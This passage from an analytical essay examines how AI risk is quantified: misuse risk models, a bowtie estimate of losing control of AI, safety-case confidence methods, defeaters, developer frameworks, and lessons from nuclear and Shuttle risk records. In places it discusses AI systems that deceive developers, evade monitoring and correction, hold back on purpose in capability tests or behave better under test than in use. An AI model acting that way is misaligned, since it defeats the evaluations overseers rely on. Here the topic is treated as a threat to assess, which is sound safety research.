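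Murray and colleagues found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the uncertainty to a similar degree, as measured by Borgonovo's delta, which compares whole distributions. When they used Shapley values to divide AI's effect among these factors, no single factor accounted for most of it across the nine models. Better data on one factor would therefore still leave the total uncertain, and an assessor looking for one bad number might find nothing wrong.

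Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and say they are more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. Comparisons are safer because errors shared by two estimates cancel in their ratio, but they can still mislead, as the espionage result shows.

The models' simplifications bias the totals in both directions. They raise the estimates by assuming that attackers have full use of an AI's abilities, whatever its safeguards, and that defenders don't adapt. They also hold fixed any probability that was already 85 per cent or more without AI. This usually lowers the estimates, but not by much, since raising three steps from 0.9 to 1 would increase the total by at most 37 per cent. The OR gates have no "leak term" to allow for routes that nobody listed, so those routes count as impossible.

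Another omission is the link between the success rate and the number of attackers. Suppose easy victims attract more criminals, so that 5 groups attack when the success rate is 2 per cent and 15 attack when it is 10 per cent. If the two cases are equally likely, the groups will average 0.8 successes per round of attempts, but multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate gives only 0.6. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the omission, but nobody has estimated how much it changes the results, or whether all these simplifications together make the totals too high or too low.

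### A bowtie model of losing control

A bowtie diagram joins a fault tree to an event tree at the unwanted event. A June 2026 bowtie analysis estimated a 12.8 per cent chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90 per cent range from 11.3 to 14.4 per cent. It lists six threats, such as AI systems that deceive their developers. For each threat, it multiplies a starting probability by the failure probabilities of two or three barriers, then adds the six results.

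That range is very narrow for such a question, largely because the simulation draws its 23 inputs independently, so high and low draws mostly cancel. If the inputs all rose and fell together, the same distributions would give a range from about 6 to 23 per cent. Complete correlation is an extreme assumption, but some of the inputs represent the same thing. Techniques for aligning AI and limits on computing power each appear as a barrier against three of the threats, and the simulation draws a separate value for each appearance.

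A bias shared by all the inputs would also push the result outside the published range. The central estimate, calculated from the most likely value of each input, is 12.4 per cent. If every input should be 10 per cent higher, it becomes 17.9 per cent. A shared bias is quite possible, because many of the inputs are interpretations of the same few reports, including Carlsmith's. The analysis cites its agreement with published expert estimates as support, but some of those estimates were used as inputs.

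The calculation treats barriers as independent, but a deceptive AI might get past both the training meant to make it accept correction and the monitoring meant to catch it. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their individual failure rates allow, the total risk would be about 38 per cent. The analysis acknowledges that correlated failures could raise the risk.

It also ran a grouped sensitivity test, setting all six starting probabilities to their lowest values and then to their highest. The total rose from 8.2 to 17.9 per cent. This range indicates the uncertainty much better than the narrow one, even though the barriers stayed fixed.

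In the other half of the bowtie, the analysis mistakes an unconditional figure for a conditional one. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 if control is lost, and concludes that emergency measures would usually work. But its formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8 per cent chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance gives about 14, which exceeds the maximum of 10 because the formula adds the scores for six different consequences.

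### Arrows and bands

A Bayesian network can represent dependence between factors, which simply multiplying their probabilities leaves out. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using one to decide when an AI system's cyber risk becomes intolerable. They object that AI companies' thresholds rely on yes-or-no cut-offs and vague words like "meaningful". They sketch a network for phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up information) in which the availability of AI tools and the quality of phishing filters may both influence the number of attacks, but they do not calculate a risk figure.

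Each arrow in a Bayesian network replaces an assumption of independence with numbers that somebody has to supply. If a variable has four states and depends on three others with four states each, it needs 64 probability distributions, one for each combination of the other three variables' states. When data are scarce, experts will have to supply most of these distributions, and experts who underestimate attackers will probably do so in every one they supply.

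Jackson and colleagues recognise that inputs can be biased. Security companies, for instance, may exaggerate phishing because they sell protection against it. Jackson and colleagues propose combining several kinds of sources, which works to the extent that the sources' errors differ. Reports from three companies selling the same protection would not help much. They also suggest giving more weight to experts who are more confident, as if those experts had seen more data. The weak correlations among Murray and colleagues' human experts are a reason to be wary of that, since some of those experts seemed confident without good cause.

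Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, are more doubtful about precise figures. Engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from the known failure rates of its parts, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts in the same way, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, and to record the assumptions behind each choice.

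The likelihood formula that Murray and colleagues quote from this framework multiplies three probabilities: that a capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. If each estimate is half what it should be, the product is 8 times too low, which moves the result by at most one band when each band spans a factor of ten. The same bias in six steps would make the product 64 times too low and could move the result by two bands. Wide bands and short chains therefore hide small biases quite well, but the assessor may be unable to tell whether a new safeguard has halved the risk. Bands also don't remove the problem of dependence. If two safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time and always fail together, treating them as independent makes the estimate ten times too low, which is a whole band.

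None of these approaches has become standard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare Murray and colleagues' scenarios with the network proposal. It finds no consensus on best practice and lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise describes the proper use and limits of expert judgement in this field as underexplored. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nevertheless requires developers who sign it to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. The code doesn't define that term, and the wording doesn't rule out a model in which every safeguard fails independently.

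## Confidence in AI safety cases

A safety case, unlike a risk model, ends in a claim, such as "deploying this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", and readers must decide how far to believe it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this with judging a weather forecaster. If forecasts of a sunny day have been wrong one time in twenty, we might be 95 per cent confident in the next one. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the forecasts are, not what they predict.

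In the two-route example, the developer claims that the chance of serious misuse is below 0.01, and might be 95 per cent confident in the argument for that claim. This does not imply a 5 per cent chance of misuse. If the argument is wrong, the chance of misuse could be 0.011 or 0.5.

A developer can be more confident in a safety claim by making the claim weaker. Few arguments could support "the model poses no cyber risk" with much confidence, but "the chance of damage above a billion dollars is at most 1 per cent" is easier to defend. Older industries have standards that specify how much checking a given level of risk requires, such as DO-178C for aircraft software. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves how much confidence is enough.

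### Passing confidence up the argument

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and judging safety cases, developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes a version in which reviewers first check the logic, meaning that the narrower claims, if all true, establish the broader one. Assessors then assign a numerical confidence to each claim that rests directly on evidence and to each side-claim, which is a condition that a step relies on (for example, that a list of hazards is complete). They use these values to work out confidence in the broader claims, one level at a time.

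The product method multiplies the confidences, on the assumption that the claims are independent:

confidence in the broader claim = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

The "sum of doubts" method defines doubt as 1 minus confidence, and adds:

doubt about the broader claim ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

If the logic is sound, the broader claim can be false only if at least one of the claims under it is false. As in the rare-event approximation, adding the doubts about those claims can count some cases twice but never misses any. The sum is therefore an upper bound on the doubt about the broader claim (one of the Fréchet bounds), however the claims depend on each other. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that the method assumes independent claims. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes it as needing no assumption about dependence.

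When a safety case needs three claims to be true and confidence in each is 90 per cent, confidence in all three is 70 per cent if no two can be false together, 73 per cent if they are independent, and 90 per cent if they are always true or false together. Barrett and colleagues point out that several claims in an AI safety case may depend on the same budget, staff and research. Such claims will tend to fail together, so multiplying the confidence levels will give too pessimistic a result, whereas multiplying the failure probabilities of backup safeguards that tend to fail together gives too optimistic a one.

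### Seven components at 99.3 per cent

Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a small piece of an inability case, which argues that an AI system is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. Nobody can test a model for kinds of cyberattack that don't exist yet. The case therefore includes a claim that the company would notice a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims support it:

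- monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day;
- staff update the safety case within five days of that;
- the company takes the model offline within one day of the safety case failing.

Each of the three claims needs one confidence figure for its evidence and another for a side-claim, and a seventh figure covers the step that joins the claims. Multiplying invented figures, mostly between 60 and 90 per cent, gave an overall confidence of about 20 per cent. The other method adds up the doubts, which came to more than 100 per cent, so it gave a confidence of zero.

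For 95 per cent confidence overall, with all seven components equal, the two methods require

product: c⁷ = 0.95, so c = 0.9927

sum of doubts: 7 × (1 − c) = 0.05, so c = 0.9929

Either way, each component needs about 99.3 per cent confidence. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard to reach for any of the claims, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case.

Suppose the assessors enter 99.3 per cent confidence for each of the seven claims, but the real doubt about each is twice as large. The correct figure would then be about 98.5 per cent, a difference reviewers are unlikely to notice. The total doubt rises from 5 per cent to 9.8 per cent by the product method and to 10 per cent by the sum of doubts. Doubling every doubt can at most double the total, because doubts about necessary claims add up like the cut sets under an OR gate. If the seven components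 were instead safeguards that all had to fail for harm to occur, doubling each failure probability would multiply the result by 128.

The total still grows with the number of claims. A case with seventy components at the same level has an overall confidence of 60 per cent by the product method, and raising that to 95 per cent would require 99.93 per cent confidence in each component.

A stated doubt of 1 per cent may be too small by more than a factor of two. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 in the causes-of-death experiment were right only 73 per cent of the time. Seven components at 99 per cent confidence give an overall confidence of 93 per cent, but if each deserves only 73 per cent, the overall figure should be 11 per cent. Engineers may do better when judging their own tests, but someone would need to check this.

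Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because they count doubt only about assumptions that someone has stated. A careless case can therefore score higher than a careful one. To correct for this, Bloomfield and Rushby earlier proposed letting assessors raise the result by hand when an argument proceeds in many small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to reproduce. An adjustment near the top of the argument could also outweigh the careful assessment of individual claims.

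### Choosing the formula

By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either method for general use. The results near the top of an argument were always very low and hardly depended on how the argument was organised. They now choose a formula for each step based on why the step has several claims. The table uses their example of three claims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

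| How the three claims support the broader one | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before | Product of conditional confidences (90, 89 and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the risk | Average | 85% |
| All remove the same doubts | Highest of the three | 90% |
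| Each supports the claim independently | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

The doubt in the first row is 150 times the doubt in the last. Putting the step in the wrong row matters far more than a small bias in the three inputs. A developer who wants to release a model has a reason to prefer the lower rows.

The seven-day claim belongs in the third row. The company can respond only to an attack it has detected, so confidence in each later claim already assumes that the earlier ones held. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore regard the product, 21.8 per cent, as the exact confidence in all three claims together, without assuming that the claims are independent.

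Averaging needs more care than the table suggests. In another of their examples, one hazard carries 60 per cent of the risk, a second carries 30 and everything else carries 10, with confidences of 90, 95 and 80 per cent. The weighted average, 90.5 per cent, is a sensible figure for confidence that the system will cope with the next hazard to arise. But confidence that it will cope with all of them can't exceed 80 per cent, the lowest of the three. An AI developer with separate claims about cyberattacks and biological weapons usually needs both to be true, and an average would hide the weaker one.

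### Several lines of support

Safety engineers call an argument multi-legged when it has several lines of support for the same claim. If the lines are independent, and any one of them would be enough, the combined doubt is the product of the doubts about each line. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing supports the claim with 95 per cent confidence and static analysis (examining the code without running it) with 90 per cent, so the combined doubt is 5 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent.

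A shared bias does compound here. If both doubts are really twice as large as estimated, the combined doubt is 2 per cent, four times the estimate. With three lines of support and the same bias, it would be eight times the estimate.

The assessor's opinion before seeing any evidence can cause a similar error. Suppose an assessor starts with 30 per cent doubt about a claim, and either of two independent lines of evidence alone would lower it to 10 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the two together lower it to 2.8 per cent, but multiplying the two 10 per cent doubts gives 1 per cent, because the assessor's initial optimism counts twice. Bloomfield and Rushby ask assessors to check first that each piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. This check rules out worthless evidence but doesn't remove the double counting.

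They also multiply the result by confidence in a side-claim that the two lines are diverse enough. If that is 90 per cent, overall confidence in the program falls from 99.5 to 89.5 per cent, below the 95 per cent that testing gave by itself. This is too low if the only worry is that the two lines share weaknesses, since testing would still provide its 95 per cent. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 per cent.

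A flaw shared by every line of support does more damage than a modest error in each. Suppose an inability case has two lines of support: the model fails a set of hacking tests, and people who use the model attack a practice network no better than people who don't. Each line has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. Both would mislead if the testers had failed to draw out the model's full abilities, or if the model had held back on purpose. The table shows the chance that every line is misleading, first with no shared flaw and then with a shared flaw that accounts for half of each line's 10 per cent. The third line in the table is of the same kind as the first two.

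| Lines of support | Doubts as estimated | Every doubt twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Two, no shared flaw | 1% | 4% |
| Three, no shared flaw | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Two, half of each doubt shared | 5.3% | 11% |
| Three, half of each doubt shared | 5.0% | 10% |

When the lines of support share a flaw, as in the beta-factor model of safeguards, the third line adds almost nothing, and doubling the doubt about each line only roughly doubles the total doubt. An assessor would then learn more from one good test of whether the AI model holds back than from several more studies that assume it doesn't.

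Littlewood and Wright studied a two-legged argument that combined testing with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They used a Bayesian network to model the dependence between the two legs. Bloomfield and Rushby adapt that network to show how a wrong specification can cause errors in both the program and the test oracle, the standard that decides whether a test counts as passed. They admit that their inputs are "plucked from the air". On those inputs, the specification is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, but such cases make up about 70 per cent of the faulty programs that pass their tests. Running more tests against the same oracle would do little to expose them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest checking the quality of the specification before testing starts.

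### The dispute over numbers

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods of calculating confidence in safety arguments and found cases where a method gives an unreasonable answer. They also worry that numbers give a false sense of precision.

An average can easily make an argument look sound when one of its claims has no support. Suppose an argument has ten equally weighted claims, nine with 99 per cent confidence and one with no support at all. The average is 89 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method is immune to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. They trust simple formulas partly because reviewers have already checked the logic and the evidence, so an argument with an unsupported claim should never reach the calculation. This review helps less when a claim passes it but deserves only 30 per cent confidence. With that claim in place of the unsupported one, the average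 would be 92 per cent.

Verbal estimates can mislead as well as numerical ones. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted the judgement that the plan had a "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers had serious worries about the O-ring seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made disaster look very unlikely. Bloomfield and Rushby cite both cases, and want to use numbers mainly to compare arguments, find weak points and decide whether more evidence is worth gathering.

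This seems a reasonable division of labour, but it does not improve the inputs. Even a formula with no counterexamples will produce an overconfident total if the assessors' estimates are overconfident. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advised using these calculations primarily for less critical systems, which hardly describes the AI systems that people worry about most. Barrett and colleagues found that producing credible figures was very difficult, though the attempt could improve a safety case by forcing people to examine each claim. They propose using several language models as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds with feedback in between. That would make the figures easier to reproduce, but they would still contain any bias the language models share.

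### Searching for defeaters

The main alternative to calculating confidence is to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why the argument may fail. For instance, a company might successfully test its emergency procedure and conclude that it could take a model offline within a day. Evidence that it might not follow the procedure in a real emergency would be a defeater for that conclusion.

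In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks and every claim above it unsupported, including the top one. The developer then has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the defeater as a residual doubt. One good objection can therefore stop a release, whereas in a calculation it might lower the total by a point or two.

Barrett and colleagues expect developers to argue for their own systems and want other people to argue against them. They propose that the team first attack its own case, perhaps by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Colleagues outside the team then challenge the case, followed by independent reviewers. Barrett and colleagues' checklist for inability cases includes a team that notices it has chosen an unusually hard test, which would make the model look less capable than it is. As evidence that outsiders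 help, the paper cites a review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. One participant credited the reviewers' different mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

They compare the arrangement to a trial, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution roughly cancel. But nothing ensures that the two sides are equally strong. The developer usually has more staff, more time and better access to the model than its challengers. If both sides have read the same research, they may also miss the same defeater.

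According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Goodenough and colleagues proposed expressing confidence as the number of defeaters resolved out of the number found, but how much confidence each resolved defeater adds is undefined. A team that resolves all three defeaters it finds would score higher than a team that resolves 18 out of 20, even if the second team has done far better work. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) ties confidence to both the number and the severity of defeaters, but this helps only with defeaters that someone has found. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a defeater should make people more confident than they were before anyone thought of it.

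A search of this kind can miss small shared biases, because a challenger finds little to object to in any single claim. If testers put slightly too little effort into every test, each result is a little too reassuring, but none is plainly wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby do allow for minor doubts that are harmless individually but may not be harmless together, so that ten might be acceptable but not a hundred. The sum of doubts gives a rough way to set the limit. If each minor doubt has a 0.05 per cent chance of making the top claim false, ten of them add at most 0.5 per cent and a hundred add at most 5 per cent.

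Even this doesn't resolve some residual doubts. In the seven-day example, the company relies on monitoring because it can't foresee new kinds of attack. If it doubts that monitoring will work in time, it has to estimate the risk from attacks that nobody can yet describe. In such cases, Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to limit the harm from whatever happens.

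### What developers have published

Most of what developers publish is far from a confidence figure. Touzet and colleagues found in 2025 that public risk estimates, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, largely measured what models can do. These measurements are inputs to an estimate of harm, but they don't show how likely or how large the harm would be. Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines on how developers should assess confidence.

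The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states the condition for release in words rather than as a probability. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous area until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A group of its leaders makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Two of these leaders could agree that a risk is sufficiently minimised while one is 80 per cent confident and the other 99, much as officials once agreed on a "fair chance".

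In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can therefore no longer make an inability argument about serious cyberattacks for Astra, so the case for releasing it has to rest on safeguards and on evidence that it behaves well. The most worrying shared flaw would then be that the model behaves better under test than in use.

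OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the process from training to public release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes three stages (research, use by staff and public release), with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to a new stage. Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

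OpenAI also concedes that alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend, can't yet be relied on by itself to prevent harm during research. That admission is useful, but it covers only one line of support. According to 日本時事新聞, the reviews don't have to reach any stated level of confidence, so an outsider can't work out whether the verdict would change if every doubt were twice as large. Publishing a rough confidence for each main claim, with the name of whoever judged it, would let outsiders check this without implying much precision.

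OpenAI has gone further in bringing in challengers. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, it announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Having four assessors is more useful than having one to the extent that they use different methods and can choose what to examine. Their findings may also become outdated quickly. OpenAI says AI safety cases are hard to make rigorous because new complexity emerges at each level of capability, and for the same reason a well-tested argument about one model may give only limited confidence in the next.

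## Correcting estimates with track records, updating and margins

Nuclear engineers and NASA have calculated the risk of rare disasters for long enough that some of their figures can be compared with what happened. Several were badly wrong, and engineers have developed ways to correct such errors using experts' past performance, operating experience or a safety margin. But each correction is itself an estimate, and its error can also compound.

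### How the Reactor Safety Study fared

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, questionable statistics and a poor treatment of common-cause failures. They could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, because they found biases in both directions. The study gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as they had done in a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which raised its estimate. It may also have missed some routes to an accident, which would have made the estimate too low.

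EPRI, the nuclear industry's research institute, concluded that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. EPRI thought that if the mean was instead too low, it was by a factor of less than 4.

Later experience suggested that the study's estimate was too low. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* counts three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in 15,080 reactor-years worldwide by the end of 2012. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's estimate. If the estimate had been right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4 per cent. If the right figure had been 12 times lower, as EPRI thought likely, the chance would have been about 1 in 25,000.

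The comparison is a little unfair to both, because they covered American reactors, while two of the three accidents happened elsewhere and Chernobyl's design was very different. But EPRI's correction was a serious attempt by well-informed people, and it made the estimate worse when measured against the worldwide record.

### How the Shuttle estimates fared

Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, people at NASA disagreed by a factor of a thousand about the chance of losing a Space Shuttle. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reported that working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. In 2011 NASA used its latest risk model, and everything it had learned from 30 years of flights, to work out what the risk had been all along. According to a newspaper report quoted by Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance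 of tragedy*, the answer was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. (Benjamin and colleagues take a figure of 1 in 12 for the very first flight from the same line of work.)

| Source of the estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Consultants using engineering judgement, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
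| Working engineers, before Challenger | about 1 in 100 |
| Consultants making more use of past data, 1983 | about 1 in 35 |
| NASA's retrospective estimate for the first nine flights | 1 in 9 |

The retrospective figure is also an estimate, and the flight record can't confirm it. NASA lost one Shuttle in the first 25 flights. The chance of at least one loss was 0.025 per cent on the managers' figure, which we can therefore safely reject, and 22 per cent on the engineers' figure. On the retrospective figures, the expected number of losses was between two and three, and the chance of no more than one was 25 per cent. The record therefore fits both 1 in 100 and 1 in 9. The evidence for 1 in 9 comes from what investigators later learned about the hardware.

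The best early estimates of the Shuttle's risk relied on how often rockets had failed before. Feynman cites a safety officer who found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs. The Shuttle had two such rockets, so this rate implied a risk of about 1 in 25 per flight from the rockets alone.

### Wrong inputs and missing routes

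An aggregate estimate can be too low because its inputs are too low or because it leaves something out:

right total = listed routes with correct inputs + routes that nobody listed

Better inputs can fix only the first part. Engineers met both problems early. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a 1953 proposal at General Electric to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster from chains of small malfunctions. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures, because its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure and their failure data did not suit the method.

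Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of the reactor study's shortfall to omissions. They count only Fukushima as an accident of a kind the study covered, and one such accident in 15,000 years agrees well with the estimate of one in 20,000. Chernobyl began with harmful actions by operators, which risk analyses of the time did not include. Three Mile Island is harder to classify. The study included a failure to get emergency cooling water to the core, but its estimate of the probability was too low because it left out the possibility that poor instruments might mislead the operators.

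People knew about the problems that caused both fatal Shuttle accidents but underrated them. Engineers knew before Challenger that the rubber O-rings sealing the rocket joints could fail in the cold, and before the loss of Columbia in 2003 that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Feynman describes how managers discounted the O-ring problem. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through, and they called this a safety factor of three because the ring would not fail until the erosion was three times as deep. But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning.

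### Scoring and weighting experts

If experts supply the inputs, an analyst can test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's Classical Model. In it, analysts choose questions from the experts' own field whose answers the experts don't know, and ask for ranges as well as central estimates.

Colson and Cooke (2017) explain the two scores in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Statistical accuracy is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would, by bad luck, do at least as badly as the expert did. If seven of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90 per cent ranges, that chance is about 9 in a million. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy is below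 a cut-off get no weight.

Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. They calculated weights for the experts from about four-fifths of each study's questions and tested those weights on the rest. The weighted average beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about one time in a thousand if weighting made no difference.

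The gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the simple averages, but their statistical accuracy (calibration) was about 75 per cent as high. An assessor who is mainly worried about bias might reasonably prefer the simple average.

Weighting also does not correct the individual experts' estimates. If three experts' estimates are 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the right value, any weighted average of them will still be 20 to 40 per cent too low.

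### Recalibration

Recalibration can change an assessment's result. The assessor described earlier gave a 10 per cent chance to each of 200 events, of which 30 happened. Raising 10 per cent to the observed 15 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.59, so an analyst might apply the same factor to the odds of all this assessor's estimates. In the two-route example, that would raise the total from 0.007 to about 0.017, above the tolerance of 0.01.

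With only 30 events, the 95 per cent range for the correction is about 1.08 to 2.34, and the corrected total could be from 0.008 to 0.035. Even a record of 200 resolved predictions, far more than most AI experts have, is not enough to determine whether the model passes.

The form of the correction matters even more for rare events. Suppose the assessor's estimates are instead pulled towards the middle, as in the earlier example where a true 0.05 became 0.14. The right correction is then to multiply the log-odds by about 1.6, which changes the estimate of 0.02 for theft of the weights to 0.0018. Multiplying the odds by 1.59 would change it to 0.031. The two corrections move the estimate in opposite directions, and their results differ by a factor of 17. To choose between them, an analyst needs a record of predictions about events as rare as the theft.

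### Updating with experience

Bayesian updating combines an earlier estimate with new evidence, in proportion to how much information each contains. For a rate of accidents, the standard version describes the earlier estimate with a gamma distribution, which has a shape a and a rate b. If k accidents then happen in E years of operation, the new distribution has shape a + k and rate b + E, as *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) sets out for equipment in space. Its mean is

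new mean = (a + k) ÷ (b + E)

The earlier estimate therefore counts as if someone had already seen *a* accidents in *b* years. Suppose an analyst starts from the Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 20,000 but isn't very sure of it, and so sets *a* to 0.5 and *b* to 10,000. After three accidents in 15,080 years, the new mean is 3.5 ÷ 25,080, or about 1 in 7,200. The table compares this with two other starting points.

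| Starting estimate | a | b | Estimate after three accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000, with low confidence | 0.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 1 in 20,000, with high confidence | 5 | 100,000 | 1 in 14,400 |
| 1 in 240,000 (12 times lower), with low confidence | 0.5 | 120,000 | 1 in 38,600 |

The observed rate was about 1 in 5,000. The second analyst's estimate is still far from it because the starting range was too narrow. Overconfidence understates the uncertainty and also slows the correction when evidence arrives.

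An analyst can update the component estimates or the total. Pumps and valves fail often, so data on them build up quickly, but those data would not have revealed the misleading instruments at Three Mile Island. Whole-plant accidents reflect every cause, including those nobody listed, but they are rare. An analyst can use both kinds of data as long as each event counts only once. Raising the operators' error rate because of Three Mile Island, and then updating the total for the same accident, would count it twice.

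Updating also assumes that the rate stays the same, but engineers usually change a system after an accident. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the Shuttle's risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, then fell in steps after major events such as the two disasters. Benjamin and colleagues report that the risk also once rose by about 80 per cent, because NASA changed how it applied foam to the fuel tank to comply with a rule against using Freon.

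### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A clean record sets an upper limit on the risk. If accidents happen at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in E years is e^(−rE), which falls to 5 per cent when rE is about 3. E years without an accident therefore give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/E. By this rule, the 24 successful Shuttle flights before Challenger ruled out only a risk above about 1 in 8 per flight. In the two-route example, a developer would need about 300 comparable deployments without serious misuse to show from experience alone that the risk is below 0.01.

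Tests of single components don't get around this problem unless the components fail independently. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 2020 result that needs no assumption of independence. If no component has failed in testing, the upper limit on the system's failure probability, at 95 per cent confidence, is

3 ÷ (the smallest number of tests covering any one minimal cut set)

For two safeguards that each passed 1,000 tests, the limit is 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.0015. An analyst who assumed independence would multiply two limits of 0.003 and get 0.000009, which is about 170 times lower solely because of that assumption.

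One observed failure can be much more informative than a long record without failures. Following the reasoning in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), suppose a developer wants to know whether a new safeguard has halved the rate of a harm that used to occur in 1 of every 100,000 uses. A thousand tests without harm raise the odds that it has by only 0.5 per cent. A single harm in those tests would roughly halve the odds. If the harm's original rate was below about 1 in 1,400, one failure in a thousand tests is stronger evidence about whether the safeguard halved that rate than no failures.

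Testing can also provide evidence about failures that nobody listed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for calculating an upper bound on the probability that the next input will cause a kind of failure not yet seen. The developer tests on randomly drawn inputs, updates the bound as results come in, and stops when the bound falls below a chosen threshold. The intuition is that if many kinds of failure have turned up exactly once, there are probably others still to find. The guarantee holds only if the test inputs resemble real use or differ from it in a known way, which is hard to ensure when attackers are inventing new methods.

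### Margins for unknown and underappreciated risks

Another approach is to assume that a new system is riskier than its assessment suggests and add a margin. Benjamin and colleagues used the history of rockets, reactors and military equipment to estimate how large the margin should be. Across 19 launch systems, about 28 per cent of the first five launches failed, four times the long-run rate. The researchers suggest margins that are multiples of the known risk.

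| Situation | Extra risk, as a multiple of the known risk |
|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and the risk has levelled off | 0 |
| New system, little time pressure, safety comes first, familiar technology | about 1 |
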